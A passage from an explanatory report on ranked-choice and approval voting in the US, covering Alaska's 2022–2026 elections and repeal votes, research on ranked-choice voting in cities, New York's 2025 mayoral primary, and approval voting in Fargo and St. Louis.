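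| Alaska U.S. Senate, 2022 | Murkowski, 43.4% | Murkowski, 53.7% |
| Alaska governor, 2022 | Dunleavy, 50.3% | Won on first choices |
| Alaska U.S. House, 2024 | Begich, 48.4% | Begich, 51.2% |
| Alaska U.S. House, 2026 | Begich, 47.5% | Begich, 51.4% |
| Alaska U.S. Senate, 2026 | Peltola, 50.1% | Won on first choices |
| Alaska governor, 2026 | Kreiss-Tomkins, 51.0% | Won on first choices |
| Maine 2nd district, 2018 | Poliquin, 46.3% | Golden, 50.6% |

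Transfers didn't change the winner in any of these eight races. Ranking may still have had an effect in Alaska, including on who won, because candidates and voters might have behaved differently under plurality voting.

Republicans adapted by coordinating in the 2024 U.S. House race. Begich won about 27% of the primary vote and Nancy Dahlstrom, the lieutenant governor, about 20%. Dahlstrom then withdrew to unite the party behind Begich, who defeated Peltola. In effect, Republicans used the top-four primary as a party primary and avoided a repeat of 2022. Sightline, a think tank that supports the reform, credits Begich's victory to supporters of John Wayne Howe, of the Alaskan Independence Party. Their second choices helped Begich reach a majority, but he led Peltola by about two points before those choices were counted.

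By 2026, Republicans were also making better use of the rankings. Three of them ran for governor against one Democrat, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, and party leaders urged supporters to "rank the red." Huang reports that more than two-thirds of voters who ranked a Republican first also ranked someone else, compared with 25% of Kreiss-Tomkins's voters. Kreiss-Tomkins won a majority of first choices, so those rankings did not affect the outcome. FairVote's unofficial count from the ballot records gives him a final margin of 57.4% to 42.6% over Bernadette Wilson. The Republican campaign shows that candidates will ask for second choices, but these candidates asked mainly within their own party, to defeat the other one.

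The 2026 U.S. House race was the only one of that year's three statewide contests in which votes had to be transferred from eliminated candidates. Begich led Bill Hill, an independent, by 47.5% to 41.7% on first choices. Hill gained more from the transfers than Begich, but Begich still won 51.35% to 48.65%. Of the voters who had ranked an eliminated candidate first, 43% ranked nobody else, so their ballots did not count in the final round.

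Transfers mattered more in some legislative races. In House District 30, Doug Massie beat the incumbent, fellow Republican Kevin McCabe, by three votes after the ranked count, and McCabe asked for a recount.

### The second Dan Sullivan

The 2026 Senate race tested how well the system handles candidates who run to confuse voters or split a rival's support. The Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan, faced Peltola and another Dan Sullivan, from Petersburg. Republicans accused the second Sullivan of running to mislead voters and tried to have officials remove him from the ballot. Alaska's courts found nothing illegal in his candidacy.

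In October, The New York Times reported that Peltola's campaign, its lawyers and senior aides at the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee had helped recruit the second Dan Sullivan. The Times relied on 12 sources, text messages and documents, according to ABC News' *Peltola campaign under fire after report that it recruited second Dan Sullivan* (2026). Peltola, the second Sullivan and the Democratic committee denied the allegations. State and federal authorities opened criminal investigations. *Alaska certifies midterm election, starting the clock for challenges and recounts* (Stone, 2026) reports that these investigations and a Justice Department lawsuit briefly put certification in doubt.

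Officials certified the results on November 23. Peltola had 50.14% and Senator Sullivan 45.78%, according to Alaska Beacon's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026). Peltola was only about 400 votes above half, enough to win without transfers. Sullivan accepted the result the next day.

The second Sullivan did not decide the race. In the count reported by Hanson (2026) in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, he received 4,760 votes, while Peltola led the senator by 12,458. Even if all 4,760 voters had meant to choose the senator, he would still have lost by about 7,700. In FairVote's unofficial ranked count, 34% of the second Sullivan's ballots went to Peltola, 23% to the senator and 43% to neither.

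The episode nevertheless exposed a weakness in the top-four primary. Peltola and Senator Sullivan together won 91% of the primary vote, which left two places on the November ballot for candidates with little support. The second Sullivan took third place with 2.5%. David Leslie, a Democrat, took fourth with 1.1% but withdrew, so Gerald Heikes, a Republican, advanced with 1%. In the four statewide primaries of 2022, candidates could advance with between 2.2% and 10.1% of the vote. Planting a candidate on the November ballot may therefore take only a few thousand votes.

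Ranked ballots offer some protection once such a candidate is on the ballot. A Republican who knowingly prefers the second Sullivan can rank the senator next, and the vote will transfer to the senator if the second Sullivan is eliminated. Ranking can't help a voter who marks the wrong Sullivan by mistake and ranks no one else. The ballot listed the senator as Dan S. Sullivan, with his party and a note that he was the incumbent, and the challenger as Daniel J. Sullivan Jr., with no party. Those labels probably prevented some mistakes, but nobody can tell from the ballots how many voters still marked the wrong Sullivan.

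Even a small number could matter in a closer election. The second Sullivan won 1.7% of first choices, and Golden won the final round in Maine in 2018 by 1.2 points. A rule requiring candidates to win at least 5% of the primary vote to advance would have kept the second Sullivan and Heikes off the November ballot. It would also exclude many sincere minor-party candidates.

Both parties have seen advantages in such candidates. In 2024, when Peltola was defending her House seat, Alaska's Republican Party supported keeping Eric Hafner, a Democrat then in a federal prison in New York, on the ballot against her. Hafner won about 1% of first choices, less than Begich's lead over Peltola.

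### Two attempts at repeal

Alaskans have voted twice on whether to end the system. In 2024, they kept it by fewer than 1,000 votes out of more than 320,000. Late-counted ballots defeated the repeal, according to Independent Voter News' *Alaska Voters Reject Repeal of Open Primaries and Ranked Choice Voting, Again* (2026).

The second repeal attempt, in November 2026, failed more clearly, despite the dispute over the two Sullivans. On November 13, the count was 53.52% against repeal and 46.48% in favor, a difference of 18,655 votes (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). The final count was 54% to 46%. The "no" side won a larger share than any statewide candidate, in a state that Trump had carried by 13 points two years earlier.

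The vote reflected more than opinions about ranking. The measure would have restored party primaries and single-mark ballots and repealed the rules on disclosing campaign donations, so voters who disliked ranking but wanted open primaries or more disclosure had to accept or reject all three changes together. Political conditions also favored the system's defenders, since Democrats won the Senate race and the governorship in the same election, and Republicans have been the main opponents of ranked-choice voting in most places that have voted on it.

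## Ranked-choice voting in American cities

The current wave of ranked-choice elections began in San Francisco in 2004, and most of these elections have taken place in cities. Dozens of cities have switched, so researchers can compare them with similar cities that kept plurality voting. Such comparisons are much harder among states because only Alaska and Maine have switched.

Most city races, however, have no party labels or take place within one party. Nearly 75% of registered voters in Washington, D.C., are Democrats, according to WTOP's *DC primary election results* (2026), so the Democratic primary largely determines who takes office. Candidates who seek support from a rival's voters in that primary are appealing to other Democrats, so such races offer little evidence about conflict between the parties.

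### Campaign tone

The strongest evidence that ranked-choice voting makes campaigns friendlier comes from the short statements that candidates write for voter guides. Huet-Vaughn and Hou collected statements by candidates for mayor and city council in 19 places that adopted the method and in bordering cities that kept plurality voting. Their main analysis covers 1,792 statements from 277 general elections between 1999 and 2025. A language model labeled each statement as positive or negative overall. Before adoption, the share of negative statements followed similar trends in both groups, so a later difference probably came from the voting method.

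In the cities that switched to ranked-choice voting, 7.8% of statements were negative before the change. Over the next three elections, the share was 6.4 percentage points lower than the trend in neighboring cities would predict. The drop was largest in the first election. When a second language model classified the statements, the starting share was 10.5% and the drop was 8.7 points.

Some of the drop in negativity may reflect fewer complaints about city government, not fewer attacks on rivals, because the statements that scored highest for annoyance included complaints about property taxes, land development and San Francisco's budget. Most candidates also appear in the data only once, so ranked-choice voting may have attracted candidates who were already more cheerful instead of changing how the same people wrote. Huet-Vaughn and Hou favor the explanation that candidates were trying not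 to alienate voters who might rank them second, but they leave the other possibility open.

They also tested whether ranking makes voters feel better about a winner they did not favor. In an online experiment, 750 people read statements by three unnamed politicians and voted for a governor, under either plurality or ranked-choice voting. The researchers chose the other four votes in each election so that the participant's favorite lost. In the ranked-choice group, the participant's second choice always won. Participants then rated their feelings toward the winner on a seven-point scale.

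The average rating was only 0.026 points lower under ranked-choice voting, and the margin of error makes an improvement of more than about 0.17 points unlikely. A two-minute exercise with unfamiliar politicians can't reproduce the hostility of a real campaign, but the result doesn't support the idea that ranking a candidate second makes a voter like that candidate more. If ranked-choice voting reduces affective polarization, it probably does so by changing how candidates behave.

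Earlier studies relied more on impressions. New America summarizes a survey by Todd Donovan, Caroline Tolbert and Kellen Gracey, published in 2016, in which voters in ranked-choice cities were nearly twice as likely as those in plurality cities to call local campaigns "a lot less negative" than other recent contests. A follow-up in California found smaller differences. In a related survey of candidates, 29% of those in ranked-choice cities said opponents had portrayed them negatively, compared with 40% elsewhere. These surveys can't rule out that cities that adopt ranked-choice voting already had gentler politics.

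Studies of candidates' own words have had mixed results. Eamon McGinn analyzed transcripts of mayoral debates in 2020, and New America reports that debates were more civil in ranked-choice cities, but Huet-Vaughn and Hou describe most of his results as statistically insignificant and question his method. Martha Kropf found more positive newspaper coverage in ranked-choice cities, but candidates' tweets contained more positive and fewer negative words in plurality cities. Denise Munro Robb found friendlier campaign mail under ranked-choice voting, along with a few cases of candidates working together to attack someone else.

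Evidence from a contest between the national parties is less encouraging. Jesse Clark found that Facebook advertisements mentioning candidates in Maine's 2018 congressional elections, the state's first with ranked ballots, were more negative than advertisements in similar districts elsewhere. Maine's races attracted outside money, much of it spent on attacks. Outside groups aren't on the ballot, so they have no second-choice votes of their own to lose by attacking a candidate.

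### Divisions between racial groups

With few contests between the parties to study, researchers have looked at racially polarized voting in cities, where members of different racial groups consistently support different candidates. These differences might shrink if candidates seek second choices from voters outside their own group.

Yuki Atsusaka and Theodore Landsman tested this for the Electoral Reform Research Group, using mayoral elections from 1990 to 2020 in the 60 largest cities of the San Francisco Bay Area. Four of these cities, San Francisco, Oakland, San Leandro and Berkeley, had switched to ranked-choice voting. The researchers sorted voters in each election into three blocs. In ranked-choice elections they grouped people with similar rankings, and in plurality elections they grouped people by whether they voted for the winner, the runner-up or anyone else.

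Because ballots are secret, Atsusaka and Landsman used neighborhood demographics to estimate how each racial group split among the blocs. They then scored each election from 0, if all groups voted alike, to 1, if they supported entirely different candidates. The four cities had lower scores than the others even before they switched, and the scores did not clearly fall afterward. The conclusion held after accounting for residential segregation and the size of each group, and under six other ways of forming the blocs.

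The study can't rule out a small effect. Only four cities changed their voting method, and the researchers call for a design better able to isolate the effect of the change. Blocs based on rankings also aren't quite the same as blocs based on single votes. Still, these elections gave candidates a chance to build support across racial lines, and voters did not become noticeably less divided.

### Who runs and who wins

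New candidates tend to run when a city adopts ranked-choice voting, but few of them are strong contenders. *Running Towards Rankings* (Colner, 2022) compares cities that switched with similar cities that did not, using data on more than 6,000 elections in 273 cities. The table shows the estimated change in the number of candidates in the first election under the new method.

| Candidates counted | Mayor | City council |
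|---|---|---|
| All | +2.13 | +1.22 |
| Those with at least 5% of the vote | +0.54 | +0.73 |
| Those with at least 70% of the winner's vote | +0.06 | −0.05 |

The estimate in the last row, which uses the winner with the fewest votes in races with several seats, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The increase in council candidates faded after one election and the increase in mayoral candidates after two. Colner attributes the early increases mainly to uncertainty about how the new rules would work. His results suggest that the near-doubling of council candidates in Minneapolis may reflect a temporary surge after the switch.

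Colner also found no effect on the proportion of candidates who were women or people of color. FairVote's May 2026 study of winners in seven California cities was more favorable. Candidates of color won 64% of ranked-choice races, compared with 36% of races in the same cities before the change, and women's share of wins rose from 34% to 44%. But that comparison spans two decades in which California's population and politics also changed, and the summary gives no figures for cities that kept plurality voting.

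FairVote reports that an average of 73% of voters ranked the winner among their top three choices, which it treats as a sign of broad support. In a three-candidate race, however, everyone who ranks all the candidates puts the winner in the top three, including those who rank the winner last.

Studies of extremism in local politics have found little change under ranked-choice voting. In a chapter of Drutman and Strano's *Evaluating the Effects of Ranked-Choice Voting* (2022), Melissa Baker concluded that ranked-choice voting is "no refuge for extreme candidates." Her conclusion counters the fear that ranking helps extremists, but it doesn't show that ranking helps moderates. Drutman and Strano report that, of the two studies in their collection that examined moderation, one found a benefit and the other found no difference. Huet-Vaughn and Hou cite a 2025 study by Arjun Vishwanath that found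 no evidence of a change in legislators' ideology.

A candidate close to a city's median voter may be far from the national one. In Washington's first ranked primary, in June 2026, the democratic socialist Aparna Raj won the Ward 1 nomination with 52% in the fourth round, according to The 51st's *Here are the 2026 Democratic primary results* (2026). In Minneapolis in 2025, second choices from two other candidates' supporters helped the more moderate mayor, Jacob Frey, hold off the democratic socialist Omar Fateh, according to the Star Tribune's *Ranked-choice voting gave voters real power on Election Day*. New York Democrats nominated the fairly moderate Eric Adams for mayor in 2021 and a democratic socialist in 2025.

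### New York's 2025 mayoral primary

That second nominee was Zohran Mamdani, a state legislator who promised a rent freeze, free buses and city-owned grocery stores. His main opponent was the former governor Andrew Cuomo, usually considered a centrist Democrat. Eleven candidates ran, and voters could rank up to five. Board of Elections in the City of New York's *Official Ranked Choice Rounds* (2025) gives these totals:

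| Candidate | First choices | Gained from eliminated candidates | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamdani | 469,642 (43.8%) | 103,527 | 573,169 (56.4%) |
| Cuomo | 387,137 (36.1%) | 56,092 | 443,229 (43.6%) |

Another 55,332 ballots ranked neither finalist. Even counting those ballots, Mamdani had a majority, with a final total equal to 53.5% of all first-round votes.

Shortly before early voting began, Mamdani and Brad Lander, the city comptroller, endorsed each other, each asking supporters to rank the other second. They campaigned together and appeared jointly on a late-night television show. *Ranked choice voting in New York City's 2025 primaries* (Hutchinson and Mohamud, 2025) uses the ballot records to trace how the two candidates' supporters voted. When officials eliminated Lander, who had finished third, 61% of his ballots went to Mamdani and 20% to Cuomo, while 19% ranked neither.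 Among Mamdani's supporters, 65% ranked Lander second.

These figures don't show how many people the endorsement persuaded, since the two men already appealed to similar voters. Voters seem to follow a candidate's advice more readily when it fits what they already think. Jessica Ramos, a progressive who had once called for Cuomo's resignation, endorsed him, though he did not endorse her. Of the ballots that ranked her first, 25% ended up with Cuomo and 27% with Mamdani. Whitney Tilson, a centrist, said he would rank Cuomo second, and 67% of his ballots went to Cuomo.

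The alliance did not decide the election. Mamdani would still have won by about 35,000 votes if he and Cuomo had received each other's transfers. Mamdani was also the Condorcet winner, so Cuomo did not lose because of a center squeeze. Lander and another progressive, Adrienne Adams, would each have beaten Cuomo head-to-head. Mamdani would also have won under plurality voting if the first choices had stayed the same.

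New York's primary therefore offers clearer evidence that ranked-choice voting rewards coalition-building than that it rewards moderation. According to CBS News (2025), Mamdani and Lander endorsed each other to keep Cuomo from winning. An outside campaign called DREAM, for "Do Not Rank Evil Andrew for Mayor," urged voters to rank a group of Cuomo's opponents and leave him off. Of the voters who ranked someone in that group first, 76% ranked another member second and 6% ranked Cuomo second. Alaska's Republicans pursued a similar strategy when they asked supporters to "rank the red." In both places, candidates cooperated with allies to defeat a common opponent, which is compatible with strong hostility between the two sides.

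Coalitions sometimes do change the winner. In the November 2026 race for the Multnomah County commission in Oregon, Serena Cruz led the field of seven through the early rounds. Hutchinson reports that Bri Williams passed her in the preliminary count after officials eliminated Nathan Ong Norris, whose supporters strongly preferred Williams. Several of the same organizations had endorsed Williams and Ong Norris. Plurality voting would have split that coalition's support between them.

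### Incomplete ballots

The share of voters who rank at least two candidates varies with the race.

| Election | Voters ranking at least two candidates |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2018 | About 75% |
| New York, Democratic primary for mayor, 2025 | 78% |
| New York, all 2025 primaries with three or more candidates | 52% |
| Washington, D.C., Democratic primary for mayor, 2026 | 64% |

The San Francisco figure comes from New America's *The Voting Experience* and the Washington figure from FairVote's *Analyzing Washington, DC’s primary results*. The New York figures come from Hutchinson and Mohamud, who found that voters there ranked more candidates when more candidates ran.

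Many voters who truncate their ballots lose nothing by doing so. In Minneapolis in 2025, 22% of voters ranked either Frey or Fateh first and nobody else, according to American Experiment's *ranked choice voting and socialism and big money oh my*. The think tank opposes ranked-choice voting but calls this choice completely rational, because a backup never counts if the voter's favorite reaches the last round. The same reasoning explains why only about 5% of ballots were exhausted in New York's mayoral race, even though 22% of voters ranked only one candidate.

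Ballot exhaustion matters more when many voters rank only weaker candidates. In the 2025 Democratic primary for Manhattan borough president, Keith Powers and Calvin Sun endorsed each other. When officials eliminated Sun, 34% of his ballots went to Powers and 24% to the front-runner. The remaining 42% ranked neither finalist.

A frequently cited 2015 study by Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan examined about 600,000 ballots from four local elections in California and Washington State and found that no winner had a majority of all the votes cast. New America objects that four elections are a small sample and that voters in them could rank only three candidates, a limit that is now less common. It adds that most American ranked-choice winners have a majority of all votes.

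Close cases still occur, as in Boulder's November 2026 election for mayor. Aaron Brockett won in the third round of the preliminary count with 50.06% of the remaining ballots, or 49.7% of the first-round total. Four candidates were still in the race, so further transfers would probably have taken him past half of the first-round total.

Advocates reply that plurality voting wastes far more votes. Across the New York primaries that needed a ranked count in 2025, 20.1% of ballots had neither finalist in first place, but only 5.6% were exhausted by the end. Hutchinson and Mohamud conclude that for each voter whose ballot was exhausted, ranking gave about three others a say between the finalists. Separate runoffs can lose even more voters. Only 7% of eligible voters voted in New York's 2013 runoff for public advocate, which cost $13 million.

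This is a good answer to the complaint that ballot exhaustion silences voters, though the comparison with plurality voting somewhat favors ranked-choice voting. Under plurality, some supporters of weaker candidates would have voted for a front-runner to avoid wasting their vote.

### Mistakes and ease of use

Outright mistakes are much less common than incomplete rankings. Hutchinson and Mohamud found that in the median New York contest in 2025, 0.2% of voters gave two or more candidates a first-place ranking, which invalidates the ballot. Comparable races with and without ranking had similar rates of this error. An earlier study of San Francisco also found similar rates under both kinds of ballot, but more errors in precincts with larger shares of older, Black, Latino, immigrant or lower-income residents.

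Spoiled ballots, which voters hand back and replace after noticing an error, are a better sign of confusion at the polling place. In Minneapolis, they rose from 1% in 2005, under plurality voting, to 4% in 2013, under ranked-choice voting. Those voters could still cast a valid ballot, so the increase reflects extra trouble for voters more than lost votes.

People also find ranking slightly harder. In Donovan, Tolbert and Gracey's survey, 61% of voters in ranked-choice cities called the instructions "very easy" to understand, compared with 73% in plurality cities. This difference is smaller than opponents' warnings suggest. In 2025, 96% of New Yorkers surveyed called their ballot simple to complete. In Washington, DC's first ranked primary, the figure was 78%, according to FairVote's *Most Washington, DC voters ranked 2+ candidates in primary election*. New America reports that brief practice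 improves understanding, so Washington's figure may rise. Surveys of voters miss anyone the new ballot discouraged from voting.

### Disputes over the research

Steven Hill, a longtime advocate of ranked-choice voting, thinks academics have treated the method unfairly. He and Paul Haughey reviewed 41 studies. In *Shaky political “science” misses mark on ranked choice voting*, Hill (2025) says the studies that found flaws tended to use online surveys and mathematical models, while those that found benefits used actual elections.

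Some of his criticisms are persuasive, including his criticism of Jason McDaniel's 2016 study, which many later papers cite. The study concluded that ranked-choice voting reduced turnout in San Francisco, but it compared three mayoral elections before the change with only two afterward. An incumbent won the first of those two with 74% of first choices, and another won the second by 60% to 40%, so turnout may have been low because neither race was close.

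Hill also criticizes a 2024 study by Nolan McCarty, which reported more exhausted ballots in areas with many minority voters. He says the pattern appeared in some elections but not others, and that McCarty relied on adjusted measures to explain the exceptions. He also notes that a group opposed to ranked-choice voting paid for the work. Hutchinson and Mohamud's analysis of New York in 2025 found that voters in districts with more minority residents did not generally rank fewer candidates. But Hutchinson and Mohamud work for FairVote, so the concern about interested researchers applies to them too.

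His broader claim is harder to accept. Colner, and separately Atsusaka and Landsman, used records from real elections to compare cities that switched to ranked-choice voting with cities that did not. They found no lasting benefit on most of the questions they asked. FairVote's California study also used real elections, but it lacked such a comparison.

Hill accuses Drutman, who now prefers other reforms, of using the series he introduced with Strano to promote flawed research. In their summary of its 15 papers, however, Drutman and Strano describe ranked-choice voting's effects on participation and representation as mostly small but usually positive. They doubt that it can repair national politics while legislators are still elected from single-seat districts.

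## Approval and range voting in elections and experiments

Only two American cities have used approval voting in public elections. Fargo used it from 2020 to 2024, and St. Louis has used it since 2021. These elections provide evidence about who wins and how many candidates people approve when the outcome matters to them. They reveal little about hostility between the parties because they are nonpartisan.

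### Fargo

In 2015, a candidate won a seat on Fargo's city commission with 22% of the vote in a six-way race, according to the Center for Election Science's *Fargo, ND makes history, first US city to implement approval voting*. The following year's two winners had 15% and 16%, according to MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system* (2026). A city task force recommended approval voting. MPR News' *Vote for everyone you like* reports that one of its members, Jed Limke, had found ranked-choice voting too hard to explain. He later led the local campaign. In November 2018, voters adopted approval voting with 63.5% of the vote (30,092 to 17,282), according to Whitney Oxendahl's testimony to state legislators (2025).

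Fargo then held three approval elections. In the commission races, the two candidates with the most approvals won seats.

| Election | Candidates | Winners and their approval | Approvals per ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2020 | 7 | Strand 44%, Preston 42% | 1.8 |
| Mayor, 2022 | 7 | Mahoney 65% | 1.6 |
| Commission, 2022 | 15 | Kolpack 42.5%, Piepkorn 38.7% | 2.9 or 3.1 |
| Commission, 2024 | 7 | Turnberg 46%, Strand 44.5% | 2.2 |

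The 2020 figures come from *Fargo's First Approval Voting Election* (Raleigh, 2020), which the Center for Election Science corrected in 2024. The article originally used a count of 18,805 ballots instead of 23,819, so older accounts wrongly give the leading candidate 55%. Most of the later figures come from approval.vote's *Fargo, ND Mayor* (2022) and *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2024). For the 2022 commission race, *Approval voting in Fargo North Dakota, St.Louis Missouri, and versus IRV* (Smith, 2022) gives an average of 3.07 approvals, while the Center for Election Science's *Fargo's second approval voting election runs smoothly* gives 2.90.

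News reports often exaggerated the rise in winners' support by comparing the 2024 results with the 2018 winners' 18% and 16.5%. Those 2018 figures understate support because North Dakota's reporting system divides a candidate's votes by all the votes cast, and each person could vote for two candidates that year. Raleigh puts the 2018 average at 1.6 votes per ballot, so the winners had support on roughly 29% and 26% of ballots. The leading winner's support therefore rose by about 17 percentage points, not 28. Some of that rise was automatic, because candidates' shares go up when people can mark more names.

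Higher percentages also don't show that different people won. An Associated Press report in Newsday found no significant change in the commission's ideological makeup. Durning (2022) argues in *Approval voting is a risky prospect* that nearly all winners in the first three approval elections in Fargo and St. Louis were established incumbents or candidates who would have won anyway. One was Dave Piepkorn, a Fargo commissioner whom Durning calls far-right. Durning wrote for Sightline, which favors ranked-choice voting, but Piepkorn's reelection still counts against the idea that approval voting reliably keeps out polarizing candidates.

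There is little evidence about campaign tone. Limke noticed people going door to door in 2022 with information on more than one candidate for the same office. But Durning cites a poll in which Fargo voters found that year's campaign more negative than usual.

### North Dakota's ban

Ben Koppelman, a Republican state representative from neighboring West Fargo, complained that approval voting elects "vanilla" candidates instead of principled ones. Reformers make much the same prediction but see it as a benefit. Fargo's results only weakly support the prediction that the method favors moderates. Koppelman also argued that North Dakotans everywhere should have the same right to pick one candidate.

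Koppelman's first bill passed in 2023, but Governor Doug Burgum, also a Republican, vetoed it as state overreach. The House voted to override the veto, but the Senate did not. Koppelman tried again in 2025 with the North Dakota Legislature's *HB 1297*, which prohibited both approval and ranked-choice voting. The Senate passed it on April 8 without voting on a last-minute amendment to exempt Fargo, according to KVRR's *Legislature votes to ban approval and ranked-choice voting in North Dakota*. Governor Kelly Armstrong signed it on April 16, saying the state needed consistent and easily understood elections, as reported in Marshall Independent's *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo’s unusual voting system*.

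Fargo returned to plurality voting in June 2026. Before the election, the political scientist Andrew Eggers warned that with five candidates for mayor, someone with little support could win. Josh Boschee won with 46.7% to Michelle Turnberg's 27.7%, according to *North Dakota Election Results*. Turnberg would have needed about 87% of the other three candidates' voters to beat Boschee in a two-person race, so vote-splitting probably didn't decide the result.

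Voters could again mark two candidates for the commission's two open seats. The winners, Chad Peterson and Nikkie Gullickson, each had between 17% and 18% of the votes cast, as small a share as in 2018. Each had the support of about 30% of voters, based on the number of people who voted for mayor. The county certified the results on June 22 (Nelson, 2026, *June 9 City of Fargo election results are certified*).

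### St. Louis

St. Louis uses approval voting only to narrow the field. Voters approve as many candidates as they like in a nonpartisan March primary, and the top two advance to an April runoff.

The campaign for this system grew out of complaints about vote-splitting among Black candidates. In the 2017 Democratic primary for mayor, Lyda Krewson, a white moderate, won with 32% against several prominent Black candidates, according to MCI Maps' *“Approval Voting” in the St. Louis Mayoral Election*. The Center for Election Science's *St. Louis, MO* describes a long-standing suspicion that white politicians recruited extra Black candidates to divide the vote. Voters adopted the system in November 2020 with 68% in favor.

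Tishaura Jones, who narrowly lost to Krewson in 2017, and Cara Spencer reached the runoff in both mayoral elections since then. The 2021 primary figures come from approval.vote's *St Louis, MO Mayor* (2021).

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary ballots | 44,571 | 34,945 |
| Approvals | 69,661 | 48,908 |
| Approvals per ballot | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Tishaura Jones | 57% | 33% |
| Cara Spencer | 46% | 68% |
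| Third place | Lewis Reed, 39% | Michael Butler, 25% |
| Fourth place | Andrew Jones, 14% | Andrew Jones, 14% |
| Runoff winner | Tishaura Jones, 52% | Cara Spencer, 64% |

*Under 'Approval Voting,' St. Louis Voters Rally Behind Two Progressive Potential Mayors* (Shackford, 2021) describes both 2021 finalists as progressives. Durning objects that when approval voting chooses two finalists, a single group of voters can choose both. Suppose 55 voters approve both A and B, and 45 approve only C. A and B advance to the runoff, leaving C's supporters without a candidate. If each voter could mark only one candidate, and the 55 split 30 to 25 between A and B, C and A would advance.

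That is a drawback for anyone who wants the runoff to offer a choice between two camps. But A would beat C 55 to 45, so C's supporters gain little from having a finalist. In a runoff between A and B, they can help elect whichever they find more tolerable. This gives A and B some reason to seek their votes, which could reduce polarization in a place where one party always wins.

Durning also cites evidence from University of Missouri political scientist David Kimball that voters in St. Louis's majority-white wards approved more candidates for mayor than voters in majority-Black wards. If this pattern lasted, white voters could have more influence over who reaches the runoff. Jones still won in 2021, becoming the city's first Black woman mayor. A map from the Center for Election Science shows that her support crossed Delmar Boulevard, the traditional line between the mostly Black north and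 the mostly white south.

### Which candidates voters approved together

Ballot records for the 2025 primary show which combinations of candidates voters approved. The table, based on approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025), gives the percentage of each candidate's approvers who also approved another candidate.

| Voters who approved | Also Spencer | Also Tishaura Jones | Also Butler | Approved nobody else |
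|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer | – | 13% | 22% | 61% |
| Tishaura Jones | 27% | – | 20% | 58% |
| Butler | 61% | 27% | – | 16% |
| Andrew Jones | 67% | 10% | 46% | 17% |

Only about 9% of all voters approved both finalists and about 7% approved neither, so the other 84% had already chosen between Spencer and Jones in March.

The last row comes closest to showing support across party lines. Andrew Jones was the Republican nominee for mayor in 2017, and two-thirds of the people who approved him also approved Spencer, a Democrat. They may have found her acceptable or may only have wanted to remove the incumbent. They also numbered fewer than 5,000, in a city where Republicans rarely compete for power.

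### How St. Louis kept approval voting

In 2022, some members of the Board of Aldermen, the city's legislature, threatened to repeal the system. Supporters responded with Proposition R, a charter amendment that prevents aldermen from changing the voting method without a public vote. It passed that April with 69% of the vote, above the required 60%.

The result is weak evidence of approval voting's popularity. In *St. Louis voters put city ward redistricting in residents' hands*, Lippmann (2022) presents the measure as a reform of redistricting and ethics rules and does not mention the voting method. The City of St. Louis' *Ordinance 71493* (2022) lists conflicts of interest, financial disclosure and ward maps before voting methods. Turnout was about 10%, according to The St. Louis American's *Voters prioritize ethics infrastructure in Tuesday's election*. Local Republicans and the city's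 Democratic Central Committee opposed the measure. The committee had also opposed approval voting in 2020.

A larger threat came in November 2024, when Missourians passed Amendment 7 by about two to one, according to The Beacon (2024). The text, in the Missouri Senate's *Senate Joint Resolution No. 78* (2024), prohibits ranked ballots and gives voters only as many votes for an office as there are seats to fill. It exempts nonpartisan elections in any city that, on November 5, 2024, already had an ordinance allowing more votes. St. Louis can therefore keep approval voting, but other Missouri cities can't adopt it.

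In February 2026 the aldermen voted 11 to 4 to ask voters to extend the top-two system to special elections for their own seats, according to the City of St. Louis' *Board Bill Number 54 Votes In Session 2025-2026* (2026).

### Do most voters approve only one candidate?

Critics of approval voting argue that most people cast bullet votes, approving only one candidate. In St. Louis's 2025 mayoral primary, 67% of voters did so, while 26% approved two candidates, 6% approved three and less than 1% approved all four. Durning estimated in 2022 that 50% to 90% of ballots in earlier approval races were bullet votes, compared with 10% to 40% in ranked-choice elections. Felix Sargent, who runs the approval.vote website, found an average of 1.3 approvals per ballot across 38 races.

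Races with few candidates lower that average. When only two people run for one seat, approving both has the same effect as approving neither, so voters have no reason to mark a second name. In Fargo's 15-candidate commission race, voters approved about three candidates on average. But a large field doesn't always raise the average. approval.vote's *St Louis, MO Alderman* (2021) gives an average of only 1.4 for a six-candidate race in 2021.

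The number of seats matters too. In Fargo's commission races, voters could already mark two candidates before approval voting, so they marked only slightly more on average in 2020 (1.8) than in 2018 (1.6). The 2024 average of 2.2 would have been impossible under the old rules.

An average also can't show how many people marked just one name. Fargo's average of 1.59 approvals per voter for mayor in 2022 could mean that 41% approved one candidate and 59% approved two, or that many more approved one and a few approved almost all the candidates. An opinion poll put the share of bullet votes in that race at 60%.

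Many voters lose nothing by casting a bullet vote. In the 2025 St. Louis primary, about 91% of bullet votes went to Spencer or Tishaura Jones, the two leading candidates. People who approved Butler or Andrew Jones usually approved someone else as well. This is roughly what the theory of approval strategy predicts. Smith calculates that sensible voters in Fargo's mayoral race would have approved between 1.4 and 1.9 candidates on average, and the actual figure falls in that range. However, the range is wide enough that voters using much cruder reasoning could also have produced an average within it.

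Advocates add, in a submission published by the Colorado Secretary of State, that even if 90% of people cast bullet votes, the other 10% could still change the winner. That is true of close races. In the 100-voter example, Center needed approval from only 22% of the partisans. St. Louis voters exceeded that rate in 2025, but most of them were choosing among Democrats, and partisans may be less willing to approve a candidate between the two parties.

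### Why people approve only one

Some bullet voters like only one candidate, while others also like a second but fear hurting their favorite.

Steven Hill, the ranked-choice advocate, wrote in 2022 that 24% of voters had approved only one candidate because they feared hurting their favorite. In the passage, which Smith quotes to attack it, Hill attributes the figure only to "another study." He doesn't say which voters the study surveyed, or whether the 24% refers to all of them or just those who approved only one candidate, so the figure can't support a conclusion about Fargo or St. Louis.

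Opponents of approval voting commissioned a poll about Fargo's 2020 election to look for strategic behavior. Among people who approved only one candidate, 30% gave strategic reasons and 57% said the ballot reflected their sincere opinion. Fear of hurting a favorite therefore affects a substantial minority of these voters, although people may not describe their motives accurately.

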